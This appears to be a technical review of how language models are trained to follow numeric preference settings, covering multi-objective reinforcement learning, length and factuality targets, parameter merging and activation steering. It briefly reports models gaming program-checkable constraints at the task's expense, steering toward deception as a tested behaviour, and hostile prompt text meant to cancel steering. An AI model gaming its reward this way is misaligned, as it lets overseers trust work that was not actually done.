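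This may also be why the method steers well. With the weighted sum alone, a 60/40 request pushes the model along (0.6, 0.4) and a 40/60 request along (0.4, 0.6). These directions are only 23 degrees apart, so most of what the model learns is a compromise that suits both requests. With matching, the two steps in the example become (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which are exact opposites, so the model can satisfy both requests only by using the numbers in the prompt. Real gradients are neither equal in length nor at right angles, so the effect will be less tidy, but this explanation is consistent with the drop in tau when the team removed the matching term.

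The published rule also has a problem once the error is within the tolerance. The penalty's gradient is then zero, and the shortest mixture of $g_1$ and zero is zero. The rule therefore sets $c_1$ to 0, and the model stops learning from that request even if both scores could still rise. Under the original constrained problem, training would have kept raising the rewards inside the permitted region. MOC's high hypervolume suggests that learning seldom stopped this way in practice, or that the code handles the case differently.

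*Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) gives reasons both for and against making the loss enforce a match to the requested ratio. It constructs a problem in which gradient descent on a weighted sum, from certain starting points, misses the preferred solution whatever the weights. It also proves that algorithms which treat the preference as a constraint can stop at a point that isn't Pareto stationary, where a small step would still improve every objective. It instead optimises the preference only among solutions on the Pareto set, which rules out those that match the preference but could still be improved on every objective.

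Whether matching is appropriate depends mostly on the objective. A penalty on both sides of the target suits length. For objectives like honesty, the loss could penalise only shortfalls. But if pushing high scores down is what separates the settings, a one-sided penalty might lose much of the control. Neither CPO nor MOC tested one.

Another option is to keep the loss unchanged and convert the requested ratio into new weights. Jiang and colleagues measure the distance between neighbouring outcomes along the front, then choose the weights so that equal steps in the request cover equal distances. In their test on Reddit summaries, this cut the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9, although the second figure varied a lot between batches. A request for 60% then means a point 60% of the way along the front, and the loss never penalizes a score for being too high.

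They trained a separate model for each weight, but translating a requested position into a weight would take less compute with a conditioned model. A developer could run the finished model at 11 settings, measure where the outcomes fall, and look up the weight that produces the requested position. The lookup can only correct uneven steps, so the outcomes must already be spread out and in the right order. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the weighted sum alone didn't produce such outcomes (its tau was 0.56).

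## Is the request easier to enforce when the criteria can be counted?

A ratio is hard to enforce partly because reward model scores have no natural zero. As a result, MOC's targets moved during training, and nobody can say what a helpfulness of 0.6 should look like. A word count has a real zero, and anyone can check it. If scoring is the main obstacle, models should follow requests much more closely when a rule or a reference work determines the score. Researchers have tested this with requests to change a text's reading difficulty or formality, to keep a minimum share of facts correct, and to reason for a stated number of tokens.

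### Reading difficulty and formality

In 2025, Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do better on a simpler version of their rewriting task. They scored only reading difficulty and formality, and each training prompt asked for a change in just one of them. The reward was the negative of the steering error, so a rewrite earned more the closer it came to the goal on both properties. For each prompt, the training program did the following:

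1. It sampled 64 rewrites and scored them with the fixed formulas.
2. It kept the eight rewrites closest to the goal and the eight farthest from it.
3. It made a rewrite more probable if its reward beat the average of the others, and less probable if it didn't.
4. It compared pairs of rewrites, $y_j$ and $y_k$, and penalised

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)}{\pi(y_k|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)} - \frac{r_j - r_k}{\tau}\right)^2$$

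The first term measures how far training has shifted the odds from $y_k$ towards $y_j$. The second is the gap between their rewards, divided by a constant $\tau$. The penalty is smallest when the two terms match, so a much better rewrite has to gain more probability than a slightly better one. MO-ODPO's loss ignores the size of the gap. That may be sensible with a learned scorer, since small gaps are often noise, but with an exact distance the size is worth using.

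The table shows average results on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
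| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, miscalibration was almost 1, the score the model would get by returning every text unchanged. After training on the full steering error, a single rewrite came closer to the goal on average than the best of 128 rewrites from the untrained model.

Rewarding only one component allowed the other to get worse. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. If the reward counts only miscalibration, two rewrites of the right difficulty earn the same amount even if one is far more formal, so this reward did not discourage the model's tendency to make harder texts more formal. If the reward counts only orthogonality, a rewrite can miss the target difficulty by any amount without penalty.

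Chang and colleagues suggest that such flat stretches in the reward may also worsen overfitting. That could explain why training on the full steering error reduced miscalibration more than training on miscalibration itself did.

Side effects did not improve. The untrained model's average orthogonality had been low because 135 of its 1,024 outputs were unchanged copies. If each copy counted as zero, its other rewrites averaged about 0.17. After training, the model stopped copying and averaged 0.160, so the share of unrequested change was about the same. The trained model altered texts much more, so its side effects were probably larger in absolute terms.

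Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both properties at once, which the model had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the properties more independently, but the gap closed mostly because results on the easier, same-direction requests got worse.

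In one published rewrite, the user wanted a less formal text, and the model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell by 17.3 points, which is 60% of its normal range. But filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading-difficulty score from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. Few readers would find the slangy version harder, so the increase probably reflects how the formula treats long sentences more than how hard the text is to read.

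In the other example, the user wanted a text that was more formal but easier to read. The untrained model used much longer words, which raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the reading level fell slightly.

### A required share of correct facts

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user state a minimum level of factuality, such as 90%. The model should then give as much information as it can without falling below that level:

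$$\max_y \; \text{information}(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(y) \ge c$$

where $f(y)$ is the share of statements in the answer that are correct and $c$ is the level requested. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't allow extra information to make up for too many errors.

The test used short biographies. A tool called FactScore splits each biography into single statements and checks them against Wikipedia. Adherence is the percentage of biographies that reach the requested level. The paper's formal definition of informativeness counts all statements, correct or not, while its introduction counts only correct ones and adjusts for length. Under the formal definition, false statements earn some credit as long as the biography stays above the required level.

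No dataset of such answers existed, so Gong and colleagues built one from the model's own writing:

1. Mistral-7B wrote a biography with no instruction about factuality.
2. GPT-4 split it into single statements.
3. Mistral-7B judged whether each statement was true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.
4. If the biography fell short of the requested level, the program removed statements, starting with the least confident, until the rest reached it.
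5. GPT-4 joined the remaining statements into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible.

Suppose a biography has ten statements, six of them correct. If we rank all ten by the model's confidence, lowest first, the false ones are the first, second, fourth and seventh. To make at least 80% of the remaining statements correct, the program has to remove the first four, which leaves six, five of them correct. To reach 100%, it has to remove the first seven, which leaves three. Three of the seven it removes are correct, but the model was less confident in them than in the false seventh statement.

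Gong and colleagues repeated this for ten levels, from 10% to 100%, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 3,302 examples about 450 people. The table shows adherence for 183 other people.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Untrained, told the level | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained, told the level | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

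Telling the untrained model the level did not help. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to follow the instruction, which may even have confused it. The lack of any benefit is more informative than the apparent harm, which is too small to need an explanation. The difference between 3.8% and 5.5% of 183 biographies is only three biographies, seven versus ten.

The prompt's wording may partly explain the failure. It asked for information that the model was, for example, 90% confident about, but the test measured how much of that information was correct, so an overconfident model could follow the instruction and still fail. Gong and colleagues say that frontier models fail at this task when prompted, but they report results only for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

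Training helped, especially at the strictest level, but asking for a given accuracy is still not always the best way to get it. A biography with no errors also satisfies a request for 90%, so a user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%. That request produces a biography that meets the 90% target at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the user asks for 90%. This is probably because the model writes fewer statements when asked for 100%, and a shorter list is more likely to be free of errors.

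At the same level of factuality, the trained model gave slightly more information than the prompted one. It would also be useful to compare the trained model with a program that removes low-confidence statements from a finished biography. Gong and colleagues object that such filtering is expensive and can make the text less fluent, but they did not test it, so it is unclear how much the training adds.

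### A number of tokens

Length is the simplest property to count. It also involves a trade-off for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Longer working usually gives better answers to hard problems but uses more computation.

Untrained models respond only loosely to a stated token budget. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With no budget in the prompt, the model used 27,300 tokens on average. Stating a budget reduced the average to 23,400, whether the budget was 4,000 or 16,000 tokens.

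Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow the number. They added "Think for $n$ tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and this reward:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - n_y|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n_y$ is the number of tokens the model used, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. A correct answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens. Among correct answers, and among wrong ones, the answer closest to the requested length scores highest. Aggarwal and Welleck call the method length-controlled policy optimization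 and the resulting model L1-Exact.

They trained it further to make L1-Max, which treats the number as a limit. Its reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - n_y) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses the whole budget earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The reward falls gradually when the model exceeds the limit, so a correct answer that runs slightly over still beats a wrong one.

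In one example, the user asked for the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. When L1-Exact had to reason for 512 tokens, it set the problem up correctly but made an addition error and answered 625.6. At 3,600 tokens, it added correctly, checked the square root, and gave the right answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512.

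At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing, in which software cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" if the model stops too early. Compared with the same base model trained without length requests, L1-Exact was about one point less accurate and L1-Max was equally accurate.

Requiring an exact length seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. When answers were about as long as GPT-4o's, L1-Max solved 47.8% of problems with an average of 816 tokens, and L1-Exact solved 42.2% with 859. L1-Max had some extra training, but it could also use fewer tokens on easy problems and save them for hard ones, while L1-Exact had to use the requested number on every problem.

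### How large are the misses?

Aggarwal and Welleck report an average length error of about 3% on mathematics, but they compare the average length with the target, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. If half the answers to a 1,000-token request had 850 tokens and the other half 1,150, the error would be zero. The root-mean-square error avoids this by squaring each miss before averaging. The table gives both errors, along with the results after another 500 steps of training.

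| Test | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error, more training | Root-mean-square error, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

On mathematics, outputs typically missed a requested length of 1,024 tokens by about 190. More training nearly halved this error but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

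The model was trained only on mathematics, and its length errors were much larger in other subjects, even though tokens are counted the same way in every subject. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that the largest errors on general knowledge came at high budgets, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. A trivia question needs little reasoning, so a request for 3,600 tokens may be hard to meet without padding.

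The trained range also has an upper limit. To save compute, Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact with a limit of 4,000 tokens, although the starting model had been trained with 24,000. On AIME 2025, the starting model solved 27.3% of the problems and L1-Exact solved 22.5%. Zavidnyi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 4,000 tokens and no budget in the prompt. Its accuracy on AIME rose by 35 points when it had 4,000 tokens, but fell 30 points behind the original model when both had 64,000, because it had stopped using the extra tokens.

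Training with many different budgets also seems to matter. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained another copy with the same sentence in every prompt, stating a 4,000-token budget. With the sentence, the copy used 2,500 tokens on average and solved 38.3% of the problems. Without it, the copy used 5,600 tokens and solved 52.2%. The copy had learned to associate the sentence with short answers, but its training included no other budgets for comparison.

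### Later work on length

Later work has also used this method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a company's reasoning model trained with both L1 rewards on five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a stricter version, which rewarded the model for landing within 100 tokens of the target. Of the length rewards tested, only this one produced consistent adherence, and accuracy was lower than without it.

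*LACONIC* (2026) sets the length budget in training instead of in the prompt. It kept the average response length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model near budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but each budget needed its own training run, just as training specialists requires a separate run for each set of objective weights.

Most users would rather ask for words than tokens. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on requests for 10 to 4,000 words, using the reward

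$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of words written and $c$ the number requested. A miss of 50 words costs 0.5 if the user asked for 100 words, but only 0.0125 if the user asked for 4,000. In L1's reward, 50 tokens cost 0.015 at any length, so a large relative error on a short answer goes almost unpunished.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models control length badly because they track poorly how much they have written. Their method therefore also trains the model to count the words in its own finished answers. Scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, while scores on four tests of general ability fell by 1.45. The counting exercise explains only part of the gain, since the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline scored within 4.6 points of their method.

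Other methods supply the count from outside the model. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) gives the model feedback on its length as it writes, which also improved control on a question-answering task outside the training data. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts eight markers that show how much of the budget remains, then cuts the reasoning off at the limit. *Length Value Model* (2026) steers each token choice towards the target length. On requests for an exact number of tokens, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from 71% to 44%. The closed commercial models in that test missed by 66% to 135%.

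### What exact control requires

Of these three cases, only length provides good evidence of control by number. Chang and colleagues' trained model clearly makes changes of about the right size, but their prompts used words such as "slightly" instead of numbers, so the test can't show how precisely the model follows a request. Gong and colleagues put a number in the prompt, but their model met requests for 90% less often than requests for 100%.

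The main difference is probably what the model can work out while it writes. It can judge length, reading difficulty and formality from the answer alone, but not whether a poet was born in 1874. Gong and colleagues used Wikipedia to decide how many statements to remove from each training example, but the trained model can rely only on its own confidence. Even a model that had learned the task perfectly would miss the requested level whenever it was confident about something false, although such failures are easy to detect.

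*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares countable and judged criteria more directly. It tested 17 models on writing documents under many constraints at once. A program checked some constraints, such as using the word "tournament" at least three times, and a language model judged others, such as explaining the event's history. GPT-5 nano's scores fell faster as judged constraints were added than as countable ones were. GPT-5.5's scores fell only mildly with either kind. The judge did not always agree with human raters, so judging errors could explain some of the difference. The constraints were also all-or-nothing, which makes them easier to satisfy than a graded request.

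Goldstein and colleagues also found a drawback to training on countable criteria alone. When they used an existing training set that rewards only constraints a program can check, models often learned to satisfy the constraints at the expense of the task. L1 is less exposed to this because its reward also checks the answer, which a program can do in mathematics. A document about ice hockey has no answer key, so Goldstein and colleagues added content requirements to the reward. This made the gaming much less common, but a language model had to score those requirements.

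## Is a line in the prompt enough, or does the preference need its own parameters?

A model can learn to ignore preference weights in its prompt. Other methods make that harder by using the preference weights to change the model's parameters or predictions directly. Some of them steer small models far better than a prompt does, but they need extra memory, and several also need more training or more computation per word.

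### Combining specialists

Rewarded Soups, which Rame and colleagues published in 2023, trains one specialist per objective and averages the specialists' parameters. With a helpful specialist $\theta^{(1)}$ and a harmless one $\theta^{(2)}$, a 60/40 request produces the model

$$\theta = 0.6\,\theta^{(1)} + 0.4\,\theta^{(2)}$$

Averaging the two specialists' weights works because both start from the same model and usually stay close enough that the weights between them also produce a working model. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce gibberish.

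Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixtures of the rewards, such as 70/30 and 30/70, and corrects for this when it merges them. Simply undoing the mixture for a 100/0 request means weighting the first specialist by 1.75 and the second by −0.75. With specialists trained at 60/40 and 40/60, the weights become 3 and −2, which amplify any error in either specialist more. That may be why Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse at 60/40, the setting they say the original paper recommends.

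Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) leaves the specialists separate and mixes their next-token predictions. At each step, the program raises each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them. The justification comes from the formula for the ideal result of KL-penalised training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If both specialists are ideal, then

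$$\pi_1^{w_1}\,\pi_2^{w_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/\beta}$$

The right side is the ideal model for the weighted sum. The formula is exact for whole answers but approximate when applied one token at a time, because each step rescales the probabilities without accounting for how the rest of the answer will score.

Neither approach trains a model on intermediate requests such as 60/40. Zhong and colleagues object that the merged model is therefore not guaranteed to handle them well.

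### Building the weights into one model

Their own method, Panacea, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Panacea writes the correction as a sum of simple patterns $u_j v_j^\top$, each with its own strength:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top + s \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, u_{k+i} v_{k+i}^\top$$

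The first $k$ patterns apply to every request, while the last $m$ each belong to one objective and get their strengths from the user's weights. Each matrix also has a learned scale $s$, because the shared strengths were between 0.01 and 0.00001 and an unscaled weight of 0.6 would have overwhelmed them. The weights are sampled at random during training, as in the prompt-based methods. Zhong and colleagues tried the method with up to ten objectives and saw no sign of saturation.

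*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a method between a prompt and new parameters. It puts eight trainable vectors in front of the prompt, where word embeddings would normally go. Two small networks turn the preference weights into a mask, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The input therefore changes smoothly with the weights, which don't need to be written as digits in the prompt.

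Ren and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way with DPO on a dataset with two objectives. The hypervolume was 0.1689, against 0.1687 for a separate model at each setting and 0.1427 for merged specialists. Training took half as long as the merged specialists and an eleventh as long as the separate models. However, the two axes were the models' errors on existing preference pairs, so the result doesn't show how well the models write. They also didn't compare their mask with weights written as text. They worried that joining a list of real numbers to the prompt would produce meaningless answers, but developers can write "0.6" as ordinary characters.

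### Conditional Language Policy

The most thorough comparison comes from Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*. Their method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), averages parameters as Rewarded Soups does, but trains the averages:

1. The program makes one copy of some chosen parameters for each objective. The objectives share all the other parameters.
2. It draws a batch of prompts and one set of preference weights.
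3. It averages the copies in proportion to the weights, and the resulting model answers the prompts.
4. It scores the answers by the weighted sum, subtracts a KL penalty, and updates the copies and the shared parameters.

Each copy's update is proportional to its objective's weight. At 80/20, the gradient for the first copy is four times as large as for the second, and at 100/0 the second copy gets no update. The copies therefore diverge without the model having to learn that the request matters.

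Wang and colleagues tried three versions of CLP. Full CLP copies every parameter, so it stores a whole model for each objective. Attention CLP copies only the attention layers, which let the model relate words to one another. The third version copies only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions. They point out that Panacea also fits this framework, with very small copies.

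CLP, prompt conditioning and Rewarded Soups all used reinforcement learning to train T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. One scorer checked whether the article supports the summary, a test that favours short summaries. Another, ROUGE, measured overlap with a reference summary, and a third rated overall quality. CLP and the prompt-conditioned model each trained for 30,000 steps, while Rewarded Soups trained two specialist models for 15,000 steps each.

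Both CLP and the prompt-conditioned model largely beat Rewarded Soups on the quality of their trade-offs. Full and attention CLP also produced wide, evenly spaced fronts, while the prompt-conditioned model and final-layer CLP produced outputs that were bunched together.

One article was about Dave Cash, a radio DJ celebrating 50 years of broadcasting. With 80% of the weight on factual support, full CLP produced "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With 80% on ROUGE, it misnamed him Kenny Cash and placed his first show on Radio London, though he had started in Canada. The prompt-conditioned model produced one identical sentence at both settings, also with the wrong name. In this case, steering towards factual support did what a user would want, because full CLP left out details it might get wrong.

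Full and attention CLP were steerable after 10,000 training steps. The prompt-conditioned model became steerable only at 60,000, and its front was still narrower than full CLP's.

The team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries that the larger model, T5-large (770 million parameters), wrote of 2,000 articles. Attention CLP improved the win rate by 16.5% over the prompt-conditioned model and 9.5% over Rewarded Soups. For full CLP, the gains were 11.6% and 4.9%. Attention CLP copies fewer parameters than full CLP, so its better result is odd and suggests that a few points' difference in this test doesn't mean much.

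With three rewards, Rewarded Soups was best when all the weight was on one reward, because it then uses the model trained on that reward alone. Full CLP was consistently better when the weight was split between rewards. Adding the reward weights to the prompt as well made full CLP slightly more steerable on one pair of rewards and made little difference on another.

### Can merging specialists fail?

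Wang and colleagues also give an example in which mixing specialists' predictions must fail. Suppose a question has three possible answers, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on the two objectives. The first specialist always gives the first answer, and the second always gives the second. With the objectives weighted equally, the third answer is best, scoring 0.75 while the others score 0.5. But neither specialist ever gives it, so no mixture of their predictions can either.

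The proof covers Multi-Objective Decoding but not Rewarded Soups, because averaged parameters could in principle produce an answer that neither specialist gives. But in an experiment on the same example, Rewarded Soups failed to find the third answer, and CLP found it.

The example also assumes training without a KL penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.2, each ideal specialist still gives the third answer 22% of the time. Mixing their predictions 50/50 raises that to 64%, exactly the ideal result for the weighted sum. So mixing fails in the example mainly because the specialists have lost all overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that mixing two nearly optimal specialists is nearly optimal as long as each gives reasonable probability to the other's answers. Harmlessness specialists that refuse almost everything might not meet this condition.

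### The later evidence for prompts

Two later methods put the preference weights only in the prompt and got wide Pareto fronts. On PaLM 2, MO-ODPO gave better compromises than merged specialist models. Three of its researchers, Gupta, Sullivan and Li, had also worked on CLP, so the change of approach didn't come from a competing group. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had a clearly higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups and Panacea. It also beat Bone Soups at all three learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried.

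This partly agrees with the T5 results, where the prompt-conditioned model also beat Rewarded Soups on quality, but the two differ on whether a prompt can spread the outputs. Panacea's low score is weak evidence against giving the preference its own parameters in general, because Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method and Panacea gives each objective only one pattern per matrix. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested full or attention CLP.

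Other recent evidence favours giving the preference its own parameters. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt-conditioned model that Karouzos and Aletras trained barely responded to the preference weights, while their method with separate parameters for each objective covered a much wider range.

### What explains the difference?

Model size partly explains the collapse. In the CLP experiments, the prompt-conditioned model collapsed to a single point on T5-small (60 million parameters) and spread out much better on T5-large. But the improvement was inconsistent, with wide fronts for some pairs of rewards and collapsed ones for others. Size also can't explain why a 9-billion-parameter model collapsed in 2026 when the smaller Llama 2 7B, from 2023, did not.

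The training algorithm doesn't explain why some methods worked and others failed either. On Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO produced a spread of outputs with PPO, while the reimplemented MO-ODPO failed with DPO. But the original MO-ODPO worked on PaLM 2, also with DPO.

The choice of preference weights used in training matters more when the preference is in the prompt than when it has its own parameters. CLP behaved much the same whether training favoured extreme weights or sampled all weights equally, while the prompt-conditioned model was sensitive to the choice. In MAESTRO's ablations, a bad choice could flatten the front. Searching for a good choice isn't always enough, since it didn't fix the rebuilt MO-ODPO.

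The methods also differ in how often they draw weights, which has had less attention. Wang and colleagues drew one set for each batch of 32 prompts because averaging the parameters once per batch takes less compute, and they did the same for the prompt-conditioned model to keep the comparison consistent. MAESTRO and MO-ODPO draw new weights for each prompt. If every prompt in a batch specifies 80/20, the easiest improvement is to make all answers more factual regardless of the weights, and a later batch at 20/80 then reverses it. If a batch mixes different weights, these general shifts largely cancel, so more of the update has to depend on the numbers in the prompt. Using one set of weights per batch affects CLP less because opposite weights mostly update different copies of the parameters. It could account for some of the prompt-conditioned model's extra 50,000 steps, and this would be easy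 to test.

The wording of the prompt probably matters at least as much. The T5 prompt contained names and numbers, such as "factuality" followed by 0.4 five times and "rouge" followed by 0.6 five times. (Repeating the numbers helped, though more repetition didn't always help more.) A small model is unlikely to have learned what kind of summary "rouge" refers to. MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective in a sentence, and removing those descriptions shrank its fronts.

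Lee and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends mainly on how steerable the model is before training, which fits most of the evidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward differences the model already produces, and both a larger model and a clearer prompt make such differences more likely. Separate parameters create the differences themselves, so they should help most with small models and with objectives that are hard to describe. To settle this, someone would have to train attention CLP and a model with MAESTRO's full prompt from the same recent base model, with the same rewards and number of steps.

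### Training time, memory and delay

The training times that Lee and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B with two objectives also cover merging and Panacea.

| Method | GPU hours | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | One model |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | Two specialists |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | Two specialists |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | One model |
| Panacea | 20.37 | One model with an adapter for the weights |
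| One model per preference | 101.94 | Eleven specialists |

MAESTRO and Rewarded Soups differ in training time only because MAESTRO needs one run and Rewarded Soups needs two. With five objectives, Rewarded Soups would need five runs, or about 46 GPU hours at the same rate. MAESTRO would still need one, though that run might have to be longer to cover so many trade-offs. Panacea also trains a single model, but Lee and colleagues gave it more passes through the data, so its 20 hours don't show how much time its adapter adds.

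The table leaves out the search for good settings, such as the five runs that Gupta and colleagues needed to compare distributions of weights for MO-ODPO. MAESTRO avoids most of that search, and CLP may too, since it worked with different distributions.

Memory use depends on how many separate parameters each objective needs. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so Rewarded Soups or full CLP with five objectives would need about 70 gigabytes. With three objectives, Wang and colleagues put attention CLP's memory overhead at a fifth of full CLP's. LoRA also saves memory, because the specialists then share one base model and differ only in small added matrices.

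Once the parameters have been averaged, they add no delay, because each token takes one pass through one model. Mixing predictions requires a pass through every specialist for each token. Wang and colleagues timed a similar method that mixes two models' predictions, and it took nearly twice as long as CLP to answer 1,000 prompts.

Fully merged models are also harder to serve to users with different preferences. A server normally answers many users at once with the same parameters, so it can't handle a request for 60/40 and another for 90/10 together if each needs its own merged model. A prompt-conditioned model can handle both together, and the prompt takes up only a little of the context, perhaps a hundred tokens with MAESTRO's descriptions.

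### Turning one instruction up or down

Three recent studies compare prompts with other ways of controlling a model. They vary the strength of a single trait or instruction, so they test whether a number can set that strength, but not how well a model handles trade-offs between objectives.

**Activation steering** changes a model's internal state while it writes. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they recorded the model's internal state on prompts that encourage it and prompts that discourage it, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, at layer 15 pushes the model towards the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 100.

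| Behaviour | Activation steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering was about as good as prompting for general tendencies and much worse for behaviour that requires knowledge. It also made answers worse, with average relevance of 44.0 and coherence of 49.3, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

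The effect of steering strength is the bigger problem for a user who wants to adjust a trait by degrees. Trait scores usually rose at low strengths and then fell as strength increased, while relevance and coherence dropped steadily. Bas and Novak found that more example data allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, but found no simple property of the steering vector that predicted how well it would work.

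**DIAL.** Published in October 2026, *DIAL* (2026) gives the dial a definition. It compares the model's predictions with and without an instruction, and combines them at a level $\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Level 1 gives the instruction its ordinary effect, lower levels weaken that effect, and higher levels exaggerate it. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the instruction ordinarily raises the first word's probability from 10% to 40%. At level 0.5 the probability is 21%, and at level 2 it is 80%. The method uses the same arithmetic as Multi-Objective Decoding and has the same drawback of needing two passes per token.

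The researchers therefore trained a small adapter to imitate the result in one pass, at levels between 0.5 and 2. For Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters and took about four hours to train on an H200 processor. It kept 96% to 99% of the model's normal throughput in a standard serving system, while the two-pass method kept 41% to 86%.

They tested it on 100 concepts that were not in the training data and scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The score rose smoothly from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Telling the model in the prompt how strongly to follow the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2, did not give fine control. But that baseline was not trained on what the levels mean, so the result is only weak evidence about models such as MAESTRO's.

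Prompts were still better at conveying exact requirements. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, Gemma-2-9B passed 72.8% of prompts with the instruction written out and at most 53.8% with the adapter alone. Using both raised this to 77.4%, but slightly hurt Qwen2.5-7B. It may be best to say what you want in the prompt and set the amount with the adapter. *DIAL* varies one level at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when helpfulness and harmlessness each have a level and conflict.

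**Conditional pretraining.** In November 2026, *Steerable by Design* introduced Mancelle-3B, a model with a separate channel for control. During pretraining, an encoder reads a list of features, drawn from a vocabulary of 844, that describe the upcoming text. The part of the model that writes the text can read from the encoder but not alter it. The features contain information that the previous words don't, so the model learns to rely on them. After pretraining, a developer can steer the model by blending the features of a desired concept with those the model predicts for itself, at 12 strengths.

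In a test on 100 concepts, Mancelle-3B expressed them more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, did with ordinary prompts, LoRA or two kinds of activation steering. One kind of activation steering came close, but only at strengths that ruined the text. Mancelle-3B was about level with prompting on Qwen2.5-3B, a much more heavily trained model, but its answers were worse overall. A 412-million-parameter version also steered better than an ordinary model of almost the same size with the same data and training recipe, so the separate channel itself seems to help.

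The most relevant baseline was a copy of Pythia that the team fine-tuned on steered conversations, with the concept named in the prompt. It expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B, although the team says the comparison favours the baseline. The separate channel's clearer advantage was that its steering held up much better against hostile prompt text meant to cancel it.

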